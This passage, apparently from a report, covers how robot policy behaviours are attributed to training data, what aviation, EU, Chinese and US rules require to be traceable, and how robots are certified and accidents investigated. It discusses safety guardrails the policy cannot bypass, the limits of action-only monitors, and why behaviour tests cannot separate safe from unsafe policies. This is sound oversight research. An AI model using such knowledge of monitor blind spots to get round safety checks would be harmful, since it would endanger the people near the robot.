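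*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) connects the two approaches by proving that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate differentiation through the training steps if training runs long enough. The proof doesn't require the loss to have a single minimum, which the classical derivation assumes and neural networks lack. This helps explain why influence functions often work in deep networks. However, the paper notes that differentiating through training tends to work better in experiments, though it takes more computation.

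Even the order of the training examples can affect the scores. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TRAK and TracIn (an older method that compares gradients from several points in training) all gave inconsistent scores when the data were shuffled differently. The same example could look important in one run and unimportant in another.

### This trained copy or the average training run

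An attribution score that changes with the order of the training data may still be right, because two training runs on the same data can produce different policies, and an episode may have mattered in one run but not the other. An auditor therefore has to say whether her claim is about the policy that ran on the robot or the average over training runs.

Suppose the developers train the household robot's policy five times on all the data, and the copies drag the bin in 90, 85, 25, 20 and 15 percent of trials. They deploy the copy that drags it in 90 percent. Five more copies, trained without the episodes of chairs and crates, drag it in 25, 20, 20, 15 and 10 percent.

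| Training data | Lowest dragging rate | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 15% | 90% | 47% |
| Without chairs and crates | 10% | 25% | 18% |

On average, the chair and crate episodes raise dragging by 29 points. But three of the five copies trained with them drag no more than the copies trained without them. The deployed robot drags partly because of those episodes and partly because of how its training run went. An auditor who reports only the average would understate the episodes' effect on the deployed robot and overstate their effect in most runs.

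Influence averaged over training runs suits a certifier assessing a training process that the company will repeat for every update. An accident investigator needs to explain the particular model that was deployed, which may be running on thousands of robots. Many published evaluations measure the average. *Daunce*, for instance, describes its scores as estimates of influence on a model's expected output over the randomness of training.

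A certifier who looks only at the average effect of removing an episode can miss something important. In a small curve-fitting experiment, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training example shifted the average prediction most. Removing a different example moved the average only modestly, but made predictions vary much more between training runs. Deleting a robot episode like that could leave the average dragging rate almost unchanged while making the next update much harder to predict. The researchers therefore propose measuring how the whole distribution of results changes, including its variance.

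An engineer can test a claim about the deployed copy by repeating its training run with the same starting weights and batches, but with the suspect episodes' contribution set to zero. If the new copy lifts the bin instead of dragging it, the suspect episodes may have caused the dragging. But training can be so sensitive that almost any small change would have had the same effect. She can check for this by repeating the run several times with the contribution of the same number of unrelated episodes set to zero instead. If those copies also lift the bin, the first result is only weak evidence that the suspect episodes in particular caused the dragging.

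In the CuraEval experiments, Xu and colleagues trained three policies on the same Square data and calculated a CUPID ranking from each, using 100 rollouts per policy. The correlations between the rankings were only 0.16 to 0.31. The top 75 of the 300 demonstrations in any two rankings had about 27 to 29 in common, compared with about 19 for random choices. Both the policies and the rollouts differed, so the disagreement could mean that the demonstrations mattered differently to each policy or that the estimates were noisy. An engineer could find out by scoring one policy twice, with fresh rollouts each time. Without that check, a single ranking is poor evidence about any individual demonstration.

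Repeated retraining can also provide a reference for a single policy. *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes a test for policies that developers have edited to remove the effect of certain demonstrations. The test compares the edited policy with 19 policies retrained without those demonstrations, and gives

p = (1 + number of retrained policies at least as unusual) / (19 + 1)

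If the edited policy is more unusual than all 19, p is 0.05, which is evidence that the edit failed. If it fits in with them, it passes, but the demonstrations could still have an effect that the test didn't measure.

Comparing the deployed policy's dragging rate with the rates of 19 copies trained without the suspect episodes would give a misleadingly low p-value, because the investigator chose the deployed policy for having dragged the bin, not at random. Comparing those 19 copies with new copies trained with the suspect episodes would be fairer, but it would again measure how the episodes affect training in general, not how they affected the deployed policy.

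### When episode length beats an influence score

*Auditing Offline Demonstration Pruning for Online Robot Deployment*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, sets out four checks, or gates, for methods that remove demonstrations. The first compares the method with random removal, using matched training seeds. The second compares it with an alternative that takes little compute, the third tests it on data held out from the original comparison, and the fourth is a search for the mechanism behind the result.

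The paper applies these gates to TRAK-Traj, which scores whole demonstrations in the style of TRAK. On RoboMimic's Can task, with demonstrations from several people, policies trained after TRAK-Traj's pruning succeeded 4.7 percentage points more often than those trained after random pruning, or about 14 more successes in 300 rollouts. TRAK-Traj did better with nine of the ten training seeds, and the one-sided p-value was 0.019. The reported statistics imply a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.3 to 9.1 points, so the improvement is probably real but may be small.

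The next checks changed the recommendation. A TracIn-style score did as well as TRAK-Traj, and removing the longest demonstrations did better than either. This length pruning also beat both TRAK-Traj and random pruning on a held-out dataset of mixed quality. There, 260 of the 270 demonstrations it removed came from the worse quality tiers, probably because less skilled operators took longer.

A developer choosing a pruning method has reason to prefer length, which takes almost no computation and worked better on this data. TRAK-Traj's scores contain some useful information, since they beat random removal, but they may be only a rough guide to the operator's skill. Any score that tends to favour skilled operators could beat random selection without identifying what the policy learned from a particular demonstration. To check for this, an auditor could compare TRAK-Traj's selection with random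 selections that have the same mix of lengths and operators.

Length isn't always a good guide, however. The expert-defined quality score that did poorly in ATHENA's real-robot tests was demonstration length, with shorter counting as better. A policy trained on the shortest two thirds did no better than one trained on a random two thirds. Xu and colleagues describe all of those demonstrations as high quality, which may be why length was little help in choosing which ones to keep. A simple baseline that wins on one dataset can lose on another, so an auditor has to run it on the data in question.

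CuraEval compared several selection methods under the same conditions, using 267 training runs in its main experiments. The table gives average success rates, in percent, on the Square task. Policies trained on all 300 demonstrations succeeded 79.7 percent of the time on this task.

| Share of demonstrations kept | Random | Shortest | CUPID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.8 |
| 50% | 70.7 | 76.5 | 77.2 |
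| 75% | 76.3 | 80.4 | 82.0 |

CUPID did about as well as selecting the shortest episodes, but took 36 GPU-hours of scoring. Its ranking was almost unrelated to length, with a correlation of −0.14, so it must have used other information. Of the six differences from random selection in the table, only the one for the shortest half was still statistically significant after correction for the study's many comparisons. This doesn't show that length is better than CUPID, because CUPID had only three training seeds per condition, compared with six for length at the two higher shares. No selection significantly beat training on all the data. For CUPID at 75 percent, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −1.5 to +6.1 points, so a useful gain is still possible.

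Changing the evaluation could reverse a result. In an early comparison with three training seeds, keeping only the shortest 75 percent of training episodes raised success from 76.7 to 86.7 percent. The researchers then changed which checkpoints they reported, the number of rollouts and the random seed for the test scenes. With the same three training seeds, the same filtering then lowered success slightly, from 80.5 to 79.5 percent. Because they made all three changes together, the results don't show which one accounted for the apparent 10-point gain.

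A method that finds bad demonstrations also may not find the ones that damage a policy. Bedi (2026) put known defects into simulated demonstrations and tested seven scoring methods for both abilities in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*. Methods that used only the actions failed on the structural defects that made policies worse. An auditor who confirms that a method finds clumsy demonstrations still has to test whether removing them changes the behaviour she is investigating.

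### A checklist for an attribution claim

Suppose an engineer claims that 40 episodes of a robot pushing chairs and crates make the household robot drag its bin. Before anyone relies on that claim, she should make these checks:

1. Compare with random removal. Remove 40 random episodes, retrain and measure dragging, and repeat this with several random draws. If dragging falls as much as it does without the chairs and crates, their content isn't the explanation.
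2. Compare with cheap alternatives. Remove the 40 longest episodes, and separately the 40 that look most like the incident. If either works as well, the influence calculation has added little, and the explanation has to account for those episodes too.
3. Repeat the training. Use the same set of seeds for every version of the data, and report the result for each seed as well as the average. For a claim about the deployed copy, also repeat its original run with the same batches, as described above.
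4. Test in a held-out setting. Use rooms, bins and starting positions that played no part in calculating the scores or choosing the 40 episodes. Fix the checkpoint, the number of rollouts and the test seeds before looking at the results.
5. Remove the named group. Take out exactly those 40 episodes, with any synthetic copies and any captions written from them, from every stage of training. Measure how often the robot drags the bin, because a higher success rate could have another cause.
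6. Write down the result that would refute the claim before retraining. If the claim is that removing the episodes will cut dragging by at least 30 points, a measured drop of 8 points with a 95 percent interval from −4 to 20 refutes it. A drop of 20 points with an interval from 5 to 35 doesn't settle the matter, and she needs more training runs or more rollouts.

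## What laws and safety standards require to be traceable

None of the main European, Chinese or American rules relevant to robots requires developers to run such checks and report which training data caused a behaviour, though regulators could require this. In these rules, traceability usually means a record of where training data came from, or a log of software versions and the machine's decisions. In conventional certification, it means a documented link from each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it.

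### From a requirement to a line of code

Aviation is the clearest example of the conventional approach. DO-178C, which the US standards organisation RTCA published in 2011, describes how developers show that aircraft software meets its requirements, and American and European aviation authorities accept it. Suppose an aircraft's flaps must not extend at 200 knots or above. The developers write this down as a system requirement, break it into software requirements detailed enough to program from, and write the code. They record two-way links between each level and the next, and link the requirements to test cases and results. If the flaps extend at 230 knots, an investigator can follow the links from the code that commanded the movement to the requirement, and from there to the test that should have caught the mistake.

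The same links expose code that serves no requirement. Developers run the tests they derived from the requirements and measure which code those tests exercised. If some code never ran, they have to find out whether a test or a requirement is missing, or whether the code has no purpose and should go. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The flaps need three tests:

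| Speed below 200 knots | Lever down | Flaps extend |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

The first two tests differ only in the speed, and the first and last differ only in the lever. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 such tests, so 20 conditions could take as few as 21 tests, while testing every combination would take about a million.

A learned policy could easily pass a code coverage test, but the result would reveal little about how the robot behaves. The program that runs the network mostly performs the same multiplications whatever the cameras show, so a single run can exercise nearly every line. The robot's behaviour depends on the weights, none of which a developer chose to meet a requirement.

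### EASA's duties on data and training

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) acknowledges in its AI roadmap that traditional development assurance is not adapted to machine learning. Its concept paper on machine-learning applications, whose second issue appeared in March 2024, sets out a replacement called learning assurance. A company that wants approval for a learned system has to justify the data and the training instead of linking each line of code to a requirement. In outline, it has to:

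1. Define the conditions in which the system will operate.
2. Derive requirements for the data from those conditions, including how accurate and how representative the data must be.
3. Record where the data came from and how each processing step changed them.
4. Keep the training, validation and test data separate.
5. Document the training process and verify the trained model against its requirements.
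6. Verify the model again in the form that will run on the aircraft, because converting it to that form can change its outputs.

This kind of check could have caught the problem in the bookshelf experiment before training. A table of the demonstrations by arrangement and background would have had an empty cell for a free-standing book against a dark background. But somebody would first have had to list background colour as a condition that matters.

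Learning assurance justifies a dataset as a whole. An investigator with a complete file could establish that the data included enough full bins on tiled floors, but not which recordings led a robot to drag one. The second issue of the guidance also leaves reinforcement learning for later, so it doesn't cover behaviour that a robot discovers in its own practice runs. The guidance is for aviation, so robot manufacturers can borrow from it but don't have to follow it.

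### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has the most detailed legal requirements on training data. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The table shows what the records the act requires would add to an investigation of the dragged bin if the household robot's policy were high-risk.

| Provision | What the provider has to do | What an investigator could learn |
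|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Manage the collection, origin, labelling and cleaning of data, and look for biases and gaps | That a filter rejected jerky recordings, but not necessarily which ones |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Describe the datasets' provenance, scope and main characteristics, how the provider selected and labelled the data, and any pretrained systems it used | The sources and the backbone, but not a list of episodes |
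| Article 12 | Build the system so that it automatically logs events relevant to risks, substantial modifications and monitoring | When the robot dragged the bin, if the provider treated this as a relevant event |
| Article 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Whether the log still exists |

Annex IV requires a "general description" of the training datasets. A developer could probably comply by reporting 20,000 hours of household tasks from named sources and describing the labelling and filtering. The investigator would then know that the developer had filtered for smoothness, but not that the filter had removed most of the lifting episodes. Article 12 doesn't fill this gap, because it covers events in operation. The draft European standard *prEN 18229-1* groups the events to log under headings such as hazardous situations, potential substantial modifications and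 post-market monitoring, none of which covers events during training.

Two other articles deal more directly with causes. Article 13 requires instructions that describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, and the deadline can start when the provider establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the AI system and the incident. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects the deployed copy, which an engineer needs for any attribution. But Article 73 only requires a link between the system and the incident, so a provider can establish that the policy drove the arm into someone without knowing why the policy learned to do it.

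The pretrained backbone comes under separate rules. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models have had to publish a summary of their training content, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The summary might show that a backbone learned from web photographs, but an engineer couldn't use it to calculate any photograph's influence.

### How the 2026 Omnibus moved machinery

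In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed when these duties apply to robots and the legal route through which they apply. It did not change Article 12, and it kept the substance of Article 10's quality criteria. Under Article 11, small and mid-sized companies, including start-ups, may now submit their documentation on a simplified form, which the bodies that assess products must accept.

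The larger change is that the Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act annex that lists product laws, because applying the Act and the machinery rules together might have led to overlaps. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A. Only a few of its provisions apply to products in Section B, and these do not include Articles 10, 11 or 12.

In exchange, the European Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide that reproduces the amendments, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. The new requirements have to reflect the AI Act's Articles 8 to 15 on high-risk systems, and Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73 on quality management, logs, monitoring and incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on standards recognised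 under the AI Act.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The new Machinery Regulation, including its logging rules |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment and biometrics |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for products such as medical devices, toys and lifts |
| By 2 August 2028 | The AI requirements that the Commission has to add to the Machinery Regulation |

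For about eighteen months from January 2027, a manufacturer may have to keep a robot's logs under the Machinery Regulation while the AI Act's requirements for training data don't yet apply to the robot in any form. According to Legal 500, the AI Act's 2027 and 2028 dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready.

The list of requirements to carry over also omits Article 25. That article requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access it will give. A robot manufacturer that builds on another company's backbone may need that information. Unless the Commission goes beyond its list, the manufacturer will have to negotiate for it without that rule.

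Medical robots follow the other route because medical devices stayed in Section A. If the surgical-camera policy became a product that needed third-party assessment, Articles 10 to 12 would apply to it directly from August 2028. The Commission could limit some of these duties where medical-device law already gives equivalent protection. A robot that holds an endoscope could therefore need different records from one that holds a bin, even if their policies are similar.

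### What the Machinery Regulation makes a robot record

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. The household robot may be excluded, so suppose instead that a hotel buys the same robot as professional equipment and it drags a bin over a guest's foot.

Section 1.2.1 of the regulation's Annex III requires control systems to keep a tracing log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale, for five years after each upload. It also requires machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy to record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep the data for one year. Section 1.1.9 requires machines to collect evidence of changes to their installed software.

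These records could show that the robot's person-detection system failed to recognise the foot and so didn't stop the arm. They might not show why the robot was dragging the bin, because choosing between dragging and lifting is not a safety function. The Machinery Regulation requires both logs only so that a manufacturer can demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and it gives the guest no right to see them.

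The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is also unclear which learned policies count. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that a model evolved during training even if its weights stay fixed afterwards, so most machine-learning components would count. The wording also supports a narrower reading. Annex III refers to the machine's "learning phase" and to an intended evolution of its behaviour that the manufacturer can foresee at the time of sale, which fits a robot that keeps learning after delivery better than one with frozen weights. Under the narrower reading, the one-year record requirement would not cover a frozen network that controls when the robot stops for people.

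The answer also affects who checks the product. Annex I requires a third-party assessment for self-evolving machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions. A policy that only moves bins, and that a conventional safety system can stop, may not need one. It might then also fall outside the new AI requirements, because the AI Act classes AI in a product as high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment.

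The regulation's documentation rules don't make up for this. Manufacturers of autonomous machinery whose safety-related operations depend on sensor data must describe, "where appropriate", the data and the development, testing and validation processes. Authorities can also request the source code or programming logic of safety software when they need it. But Article 3 defines source code as software in a programming language that humans can understand. A network's weights don't fit that definition, although an authority might argue that they are part of the programming logic.

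The only requirement to explain a robot's behaviour is in section 1.1.6, on ergonomics. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine has to communicate its planned actions to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why". A message that the bin is too heavy to lift would presumably satisfy this without mentioning training data. Experiments with driving models also suggest that a policy's written reasoning may not reflect how it chose the action.

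### Robot and functional-safety standards

Manufacturers usually demonstrate compliance by following technical standards. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for robots and another for the installations that contain them. Its functional-safety requirements cover functions such as emergency stops and limits on speed and force. An engineer can show that these functions work reliably without examining the policy that chooses the robot's movements. The standard therefore allows a robot to be certified with little regard for where those movements came from.

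IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires more tracing. Its 2010 edition recommends links in both directions between safety requirements, software design and tests, more strongly at higher safety levels. Like DO-178C, it assumes that people wrote the software to meet requirements. Its main reference to AI, an entry in a table of design techniques, advises against using AI to correct faults at the three highest of its four safety levels. The entry does not ban learned components in general, but the standard offers no method for justifying training data.

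ISO and IEC have started to fill this gap. Their 2024 technical report TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing functional-safety standards can cover, technology that needs additional measures, and technology for which no known measures are enough. It describes options and sets no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn this work into requirements, with guidance and examples in further parts, but it was still in development in 2025. ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial robots that have to balance actively, such as humanoids, was also in development. These robots can fall on someone when their power is cut, whatever data the policy learned from, so even a finished standard could address this hazard without any rule on training data.

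### Chinese and American practice

In June 2026 Beijing's internet regulator approved two robot models from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center under China's rules for generative AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Humanoid Robot Center Secures Regulatory First with Dual Foundational AI Approvals* (2026). One interprets scenes and plans tasks, and the other predicts physical events such as collisions. The trade-press report describes more than 100,000 simulated test cases covering "data lineage", content safety and unusual situations in homes, factories and elderly care. It doesn't explain how a simulated test could establish where data came from.

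China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to explain the sources, size and types of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work when regulators ask. Under TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, developers should hold a licence for open data, collection records for data they gathered themselves and a contract for data they bought. Data lineage in these texts therefore probably means provenance, or where the data came from. A developer could produce every licence, record and contract without knowing which recordings affected a behaviour. The measures apply to services that generate content such as text, images and video for the public, so approval of a planning model does not cover the policy that moves the arm.

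OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, has no standard specific to robots. It relies on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, and refers to voluntary industry standards. American regulators have sometimes required companies to trace data to the models trained on it. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-app company, to delete the models it had developed with users' photographs. A robotics company under a similar order would have to know which policies it had trained on a customer's recordings, but wouldn't have to show that the recordings changed what any robot did.

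In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that European data-protection authorities may similarly order a company to erase an unlawfully processed dataset or, in some cases, the model itself. For the customer who wants recordings of his building deleted, provenance is therefore more useful than an influence score.

Proposals from outside government also concentrate on records. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* recommends recording the datasets, assumptions and simulation versions behind a system's training evidence. It also suggests keeping records during operation of the sensor state, the model and controller versions, the proposed action and the safety system's decision. These records would help reconstruct an incident, but the commentary doesn't propose attributing the action to particular training data. The survey *Towards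 Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) includes traceability in the evidence for limited claims about a particular robot, task and environment. It also proposes a scale of trust levels, but says the scale is not a basis for certification.

### The requirement that no rule contains

The table compares the rules in force or due to apply. It leaves out ISO/IEC TS 22440 and ISO 25785-1, whose requirements were not final in 2025.

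| Rule | Data recorded | Versions and decisions logged | Behaviour causally attributed to data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Not applicable to hand-written code | Software versions, with links between requirements, code and tests | Empty; behaviour traces to requirements and code |
| EASA learning assurance | Origin, processing and coverage | Model versions and operational data | Empty |
| AI Act, for products such as medical robots | Articles 10 and 11, Annex IV | Articles 12 and 19 | Empty |
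| Machinery Regulation from January 2027 | A general description, for some autonomous machinery | Safety-software versions for five years; some safety decisions for one year | Empty |
| AI requirements due in the Machinery Regulation by August 2028 | Must reflect Articles 10 and 11 | Must reflect Articles 12 and 19 | Not on the list |
| ISO 10218:2025 and IEC 61508 | Empty | Versions and changes of safety-related software | Empty |
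| China's Interim Measures | Sources, size, types and labelling rules | Empty for a robot's decisions | Empty |
| OSHA's rules | Empty | Empty | Empty |

None of these texts explains why the last column is empty. The empty data cells are easier to explain, because IEC 61508 predates large learned policies, ISO 10218 focuses on safety functions, and OSHA has written no robot standard.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, comes closest to an official explanation. In its recitals, the legislators recognised that an injured person might have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to prove a causal link, so they eased the burden of proof. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or its link to the injury is likely, the court must presume it, and the manufacturer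 can try to rebut the presumption. Courts can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which may give the injured hotel guest a way to obtain the logs. Because the directive concerns the link between a defect and an injury, the guest can win without anyone finding the training episodes from which the robot learned to drag.

For a similar reason, product-safety law does not require attribution. Under Article 45 of the Machinery Regulation, authorities can order a manufacturer to withdraw a machine that presents a risk, even if the machine meets every requirement. They have to establish the risk without necessarily tracing it to the training data.

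A duty to attribute behaviour to training episodes would also be hard to enforce at present. Influence rankings can differ between policies trained on the same data, so an inspector would have to retrain the policy repeatedly to check a manufacturer's ranking. No standard specifies how many training runs or rollouts would be enough.

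## Certifying and investigating a robot when attribution is incomplete

No rule requires a certifier to ask which training episodes taught a robot a behaviour, but she may still wonder whether she can approve the robot without knowing. She could rely on safety limits that work whatever the policy has learned, on tests of the robot's behaviour, or on evidence about its training data. A hypothetical accident helps to compare these options. A household robot tidying a kitchen picks up a soft toy and puts it down on a hot stove. The toy catches fire, even though the arm moves slowly, grips gently, stays inside its permitted area and touches nobody.

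### Limits that work whatever the policy learned

ISO 10218 allows a certifier to check a robot's limits on speed and force without examining its policy. If these limits, and any that keep the arm away from people, are independent of the policy, they protect people equally well whether the training episodes were good or bad, and the developer can update the policy without proving the limits again.

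*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for this approach. It argues that every plan and command should pass through checks that the policy can't bypass and that share no weights or training objectives with it. An "action gate" keeps motor commands within physical limits. A "decision gate" examines the plan before the robot starts, and can reject it or ask the user to clarify. In one hypothetical case, a child walks in while a robot is carrying a hot pan. Stopping would leave the robot holding the pan, so the action gate increases the minimum distance between the robot and the child from 0.3 metres to 1 metre, and the robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away.

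NVIDIA sells hardware and software for independent checks under the name Halos for Robotics. The hardware includes a "safety island", a processor with its own power, clock and connections, physically isolated from the main processors. NVIDIA says it can support the second-highest safety level of IEC 61508. Cameras around a worksite can add to the robot's own view, and Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building the platform into its system for detecting people. This is the vendor's description, and a robot built on capable hardware can still be unsafe. Some published robot software has far less protection. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) reports that OpenVLA's deployment script sends the policy's outputs to the motors without checking them against any bounds.

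The action gate would let the robot put the toy on the stove, because no command exceeds a physical limit. Kim and colleagues accept this, citing a rule against putting soft toys on hot stoves as an example of something such limits can't express. The decision gate might stop the robot, but it would have to recognise the toy, the stove and the heat, which probably takes another large pretrained model. Kim and colleagues warn that such a model may share training data with the policy, so both could miss the same hazard. The certifier would then need to know both models' training data to judge how independent the gate is of the policy.

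Physical signals may also give little warning that a robot is doing the wrong thing. Gupta ran ACT, a small policy that predicts chunks of actions, on a simulated two-armed task, and it failed in 19 of 50 runs. When a failed run was compared with a successful one, both chosen at random, the failed run had more speed violations only 52 percent of the time, about the same as chance. Joint reversals were a much better sign of failure, since the failed run had more of them 91 percent of the time. But Gupta calculated these figures from whole runs, so they don't show that a monitor could raise the alarm in time. They also concern failure at the task, whereas speed limits are meant to reduce injuries. Neither measure would detect a steady movement towards the wrong place, and nor would any monitor that receives only the robot's actions.

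### What tests of behaviour can establish

Tests cover the whole robot, including its motors and safety devices, and an outside laboratory can run them without the developer's data. They also produce a number that a certifier can compare with a limit. Suppose the robot completes n independent trials without causing harm. If the true probability of harm is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that the result leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that satisfies

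(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which for a large n gives

p ≈ 3/n

If a robot completes 300 trials without harm, we can be 95 percent confident that its rate of harm is at most about 1 percent per trial. After 30,000 harmless trials, that bound falls to about 1 in 10,000. At two minutes each, 30,000 trials take 1,000 hours, which twenty robots could finish in a little over six eight-hour days. That may still not be enough, because a thousand robots each doing 50 tasks a day would cause five accidents a day at a rate of 1 in 10,000. A single accident during the test also raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials.

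The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), on software agents built from language models, defines a certificate as a bound, the assumptions behind it and a scope that states where it applies, including the mix of tasks and the model versions. The certificate does not cover an upgraded model. For the household robot, the scope would have to name the kinds of kitchen and object as well as the policy version.

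Liu's *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (ICML 2026) shows why more testing of the same kind may not help. A safe policy and an unsafe one can behave identically in every situation the tests reach and differ only in one the tests never reach, so no analysis of the test results can tell them apart. If the tests reach the dangerous situation with a small probability ε, the number of trials needed to detect the problem grows in proportion to 1/ε. For example, if 1 in 10,000 ordinary trials has both a toy to tidy away and a hot stove within reach, a tester needs about 30,000 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing this combination at least once. If she keeps the stove off for safety, she will never see it, however many trials she runs.

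An experiment in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* shows how much the starting position can matter. The researchers trained policies on 130 demonstrations of moving a cup to a target, including 30 in which the robot let go in the wrong place and knocked the target over. The version of π0.5 trained on all 130 failed from 18 of 20 starting positions and succeeded from the other two. If the policy succeeds reliably from those two positions, a tester who used only them could record a hundred successes in a row and conclude that the failure rate was at most 3 percent.

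A success rate also combines different kinds of failure. In *RoboSemanticBench* (2026), robots have to pick up the block that stands for the right answer. Most of the VLAs tested could grasp a block, but their successful grasps were of the right block only about as often as chance (25 percent with four blocks). *From Intention to Execution* (2025) found nearly the reverse on other tasks: most policies built on vision-language models showed the right intention 80 to 100 percent of the time but completed far fewer tasks. A robot that reaches for the right object and drops it needs a different safeguard from one that firmly grasps the wrong object.

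Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, add that success rates can't be used to tell whether an ability came from robot data or from web pretraining. Developers usually call an object unfamiliar if it is missing from the robot data, although the backbone may have learned from many pictures of it. A robot that passes a test with "unfamiliar" toys may therefore do worse with toys that are also new to the backbone. Chen and colleagues propose keeping the instruction and the meaning of the task the same while changing a physical property such as weight or friction. This test requires no access to the policy's weights or training data, and it would have revealed that the recycling bin policy could only slide the bin.

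Staging a toy beside a hot stove would expose the other accident just as directly, if someone thought of it.

### Training records as a guide to what to test

Liu lists several possible links between test results and untested situations: a wider range of tests, restrictions on what the policy can do, and trusted evidence other than the robot's behaviour. Training records could supply some of that evidence. Suppose the developer's inventory contains 350 episodes in which a robot puts something on a stove, and the stove is cold in all of them because the operators were being careful. The certifier has reason to suspect that the policy would put objects on a stove even when it is hot. She spends two hours running 60 trials with a heated plate and a fireproof toy. If the robot puts the toy on the plate in 40 of them, she has found a hazard that ordinary testing could have missed in 30,000 trials.

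She might learn more from influence scores. If the behaviour depends mainly on the 350 stove episodes, stoves are the obvious thing to test. If it depends on thousands of episodes of putting things on counters, the robot may treat any flat surface as a shelf, and she should also test heaters and the tops of toasters.

This approach has weaknesses too. The inventory reveals the gap only if someone recorded whether the stove was hot or thought to look. It can't cover web data that the backbone's developer kept private. Even hundreds of hot-stove episodes wouldn't guarantee that the policy had learned to avoid hot stoves. Attribution can trace a behaviour only after someone has observed or staged it, and influence rankings from different training runs on the same data may barely agree.

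On present evidence, a certifier has good reason to demand training records but little reason to demand influence scores. Limits that don't depend on the policy protect people from some of the errors she can't foresee. For example, a barrier that keeps the arm away from the stove prevents this accident even if no one knows what the policy learned about stoves. Tests then measure the remaining risk in stated conditions, which the training records help her choose. If the developer can't supply those records, she can approve a narrower use.

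### Investigating the knocked-over glasses

An investigator starts from a failure that has already happened, so she has a specific behaviour to trace. Suppose a restaurant's table-setting robot knocks over a glass in 6 of 200 trials, a rate of 3 percent with a 95 percent interval of about 1.4 to 6.4 percent. This investigation is invented, but the calculations are real.

She first has the company stop updating the robot and keep copies of the policy, the controller, the safety software, the logs and the training records. Then she checks whether the policy or a person was moving the arm. According to Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, an article by a product-liability lawyer, the home robot NEO ships with roughly 60 to 70 percent autonomy, and a remote human operator handles the rest. If an operator knocked over the glass, no training episode explains it. The same is true if the arm strayed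 from the path the policy commanded, so she compares the commands with the recorded movement. In this case the policy was in control and the arm followed its commands.

The investigator next tries to reproduce the failure. All six failures happened while the robot was putting down a plate beside a stemmed glass. Only 25 of the 200 trials had this arrangement, so the failure rate was 24 percent with it and zero without it. Because she noticed the pattern after seeing the failures, she checks it in new trials. A glass falls in 24 of 100 trials with the arrangement and in none of 100 without it. She then replaces the glass with an opaque cup of the same shape and weight. The robot knocks the cup over about as often, so difficulty in seeing clear glass is probably not the main cause.

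Reproducing the failure this way makes the later steps practical because they need fewer rollouts. Confirming that the failure rate has fallen from 3 to 1 percent in ordinary trials takes about 765 rollouts per policy, by the sample-size formula used earlier with each policy's own variance. Confirming a fall from 24 to 8 percent in the reproduced conditions, also a two-thirds reduction, takes about 79. But the result then covers only plates beside stemmed glasses.

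She now searches the 1,200 post-training demonstrations for episodes that resemble the failed rollouts up to the moment before contact. Of the 50 closest, 38 come from one cafeteria, which supplied only 90 of the 1,200. When she searches from rollouts in which the glass stayed upright, 9 come from the cafeteria. The cafeteria videos show operators sliding plates into place and nudging heavy plastic tumblers aside. Nudging was harmless with the tumblers, but it would knock over a stemmed glass.

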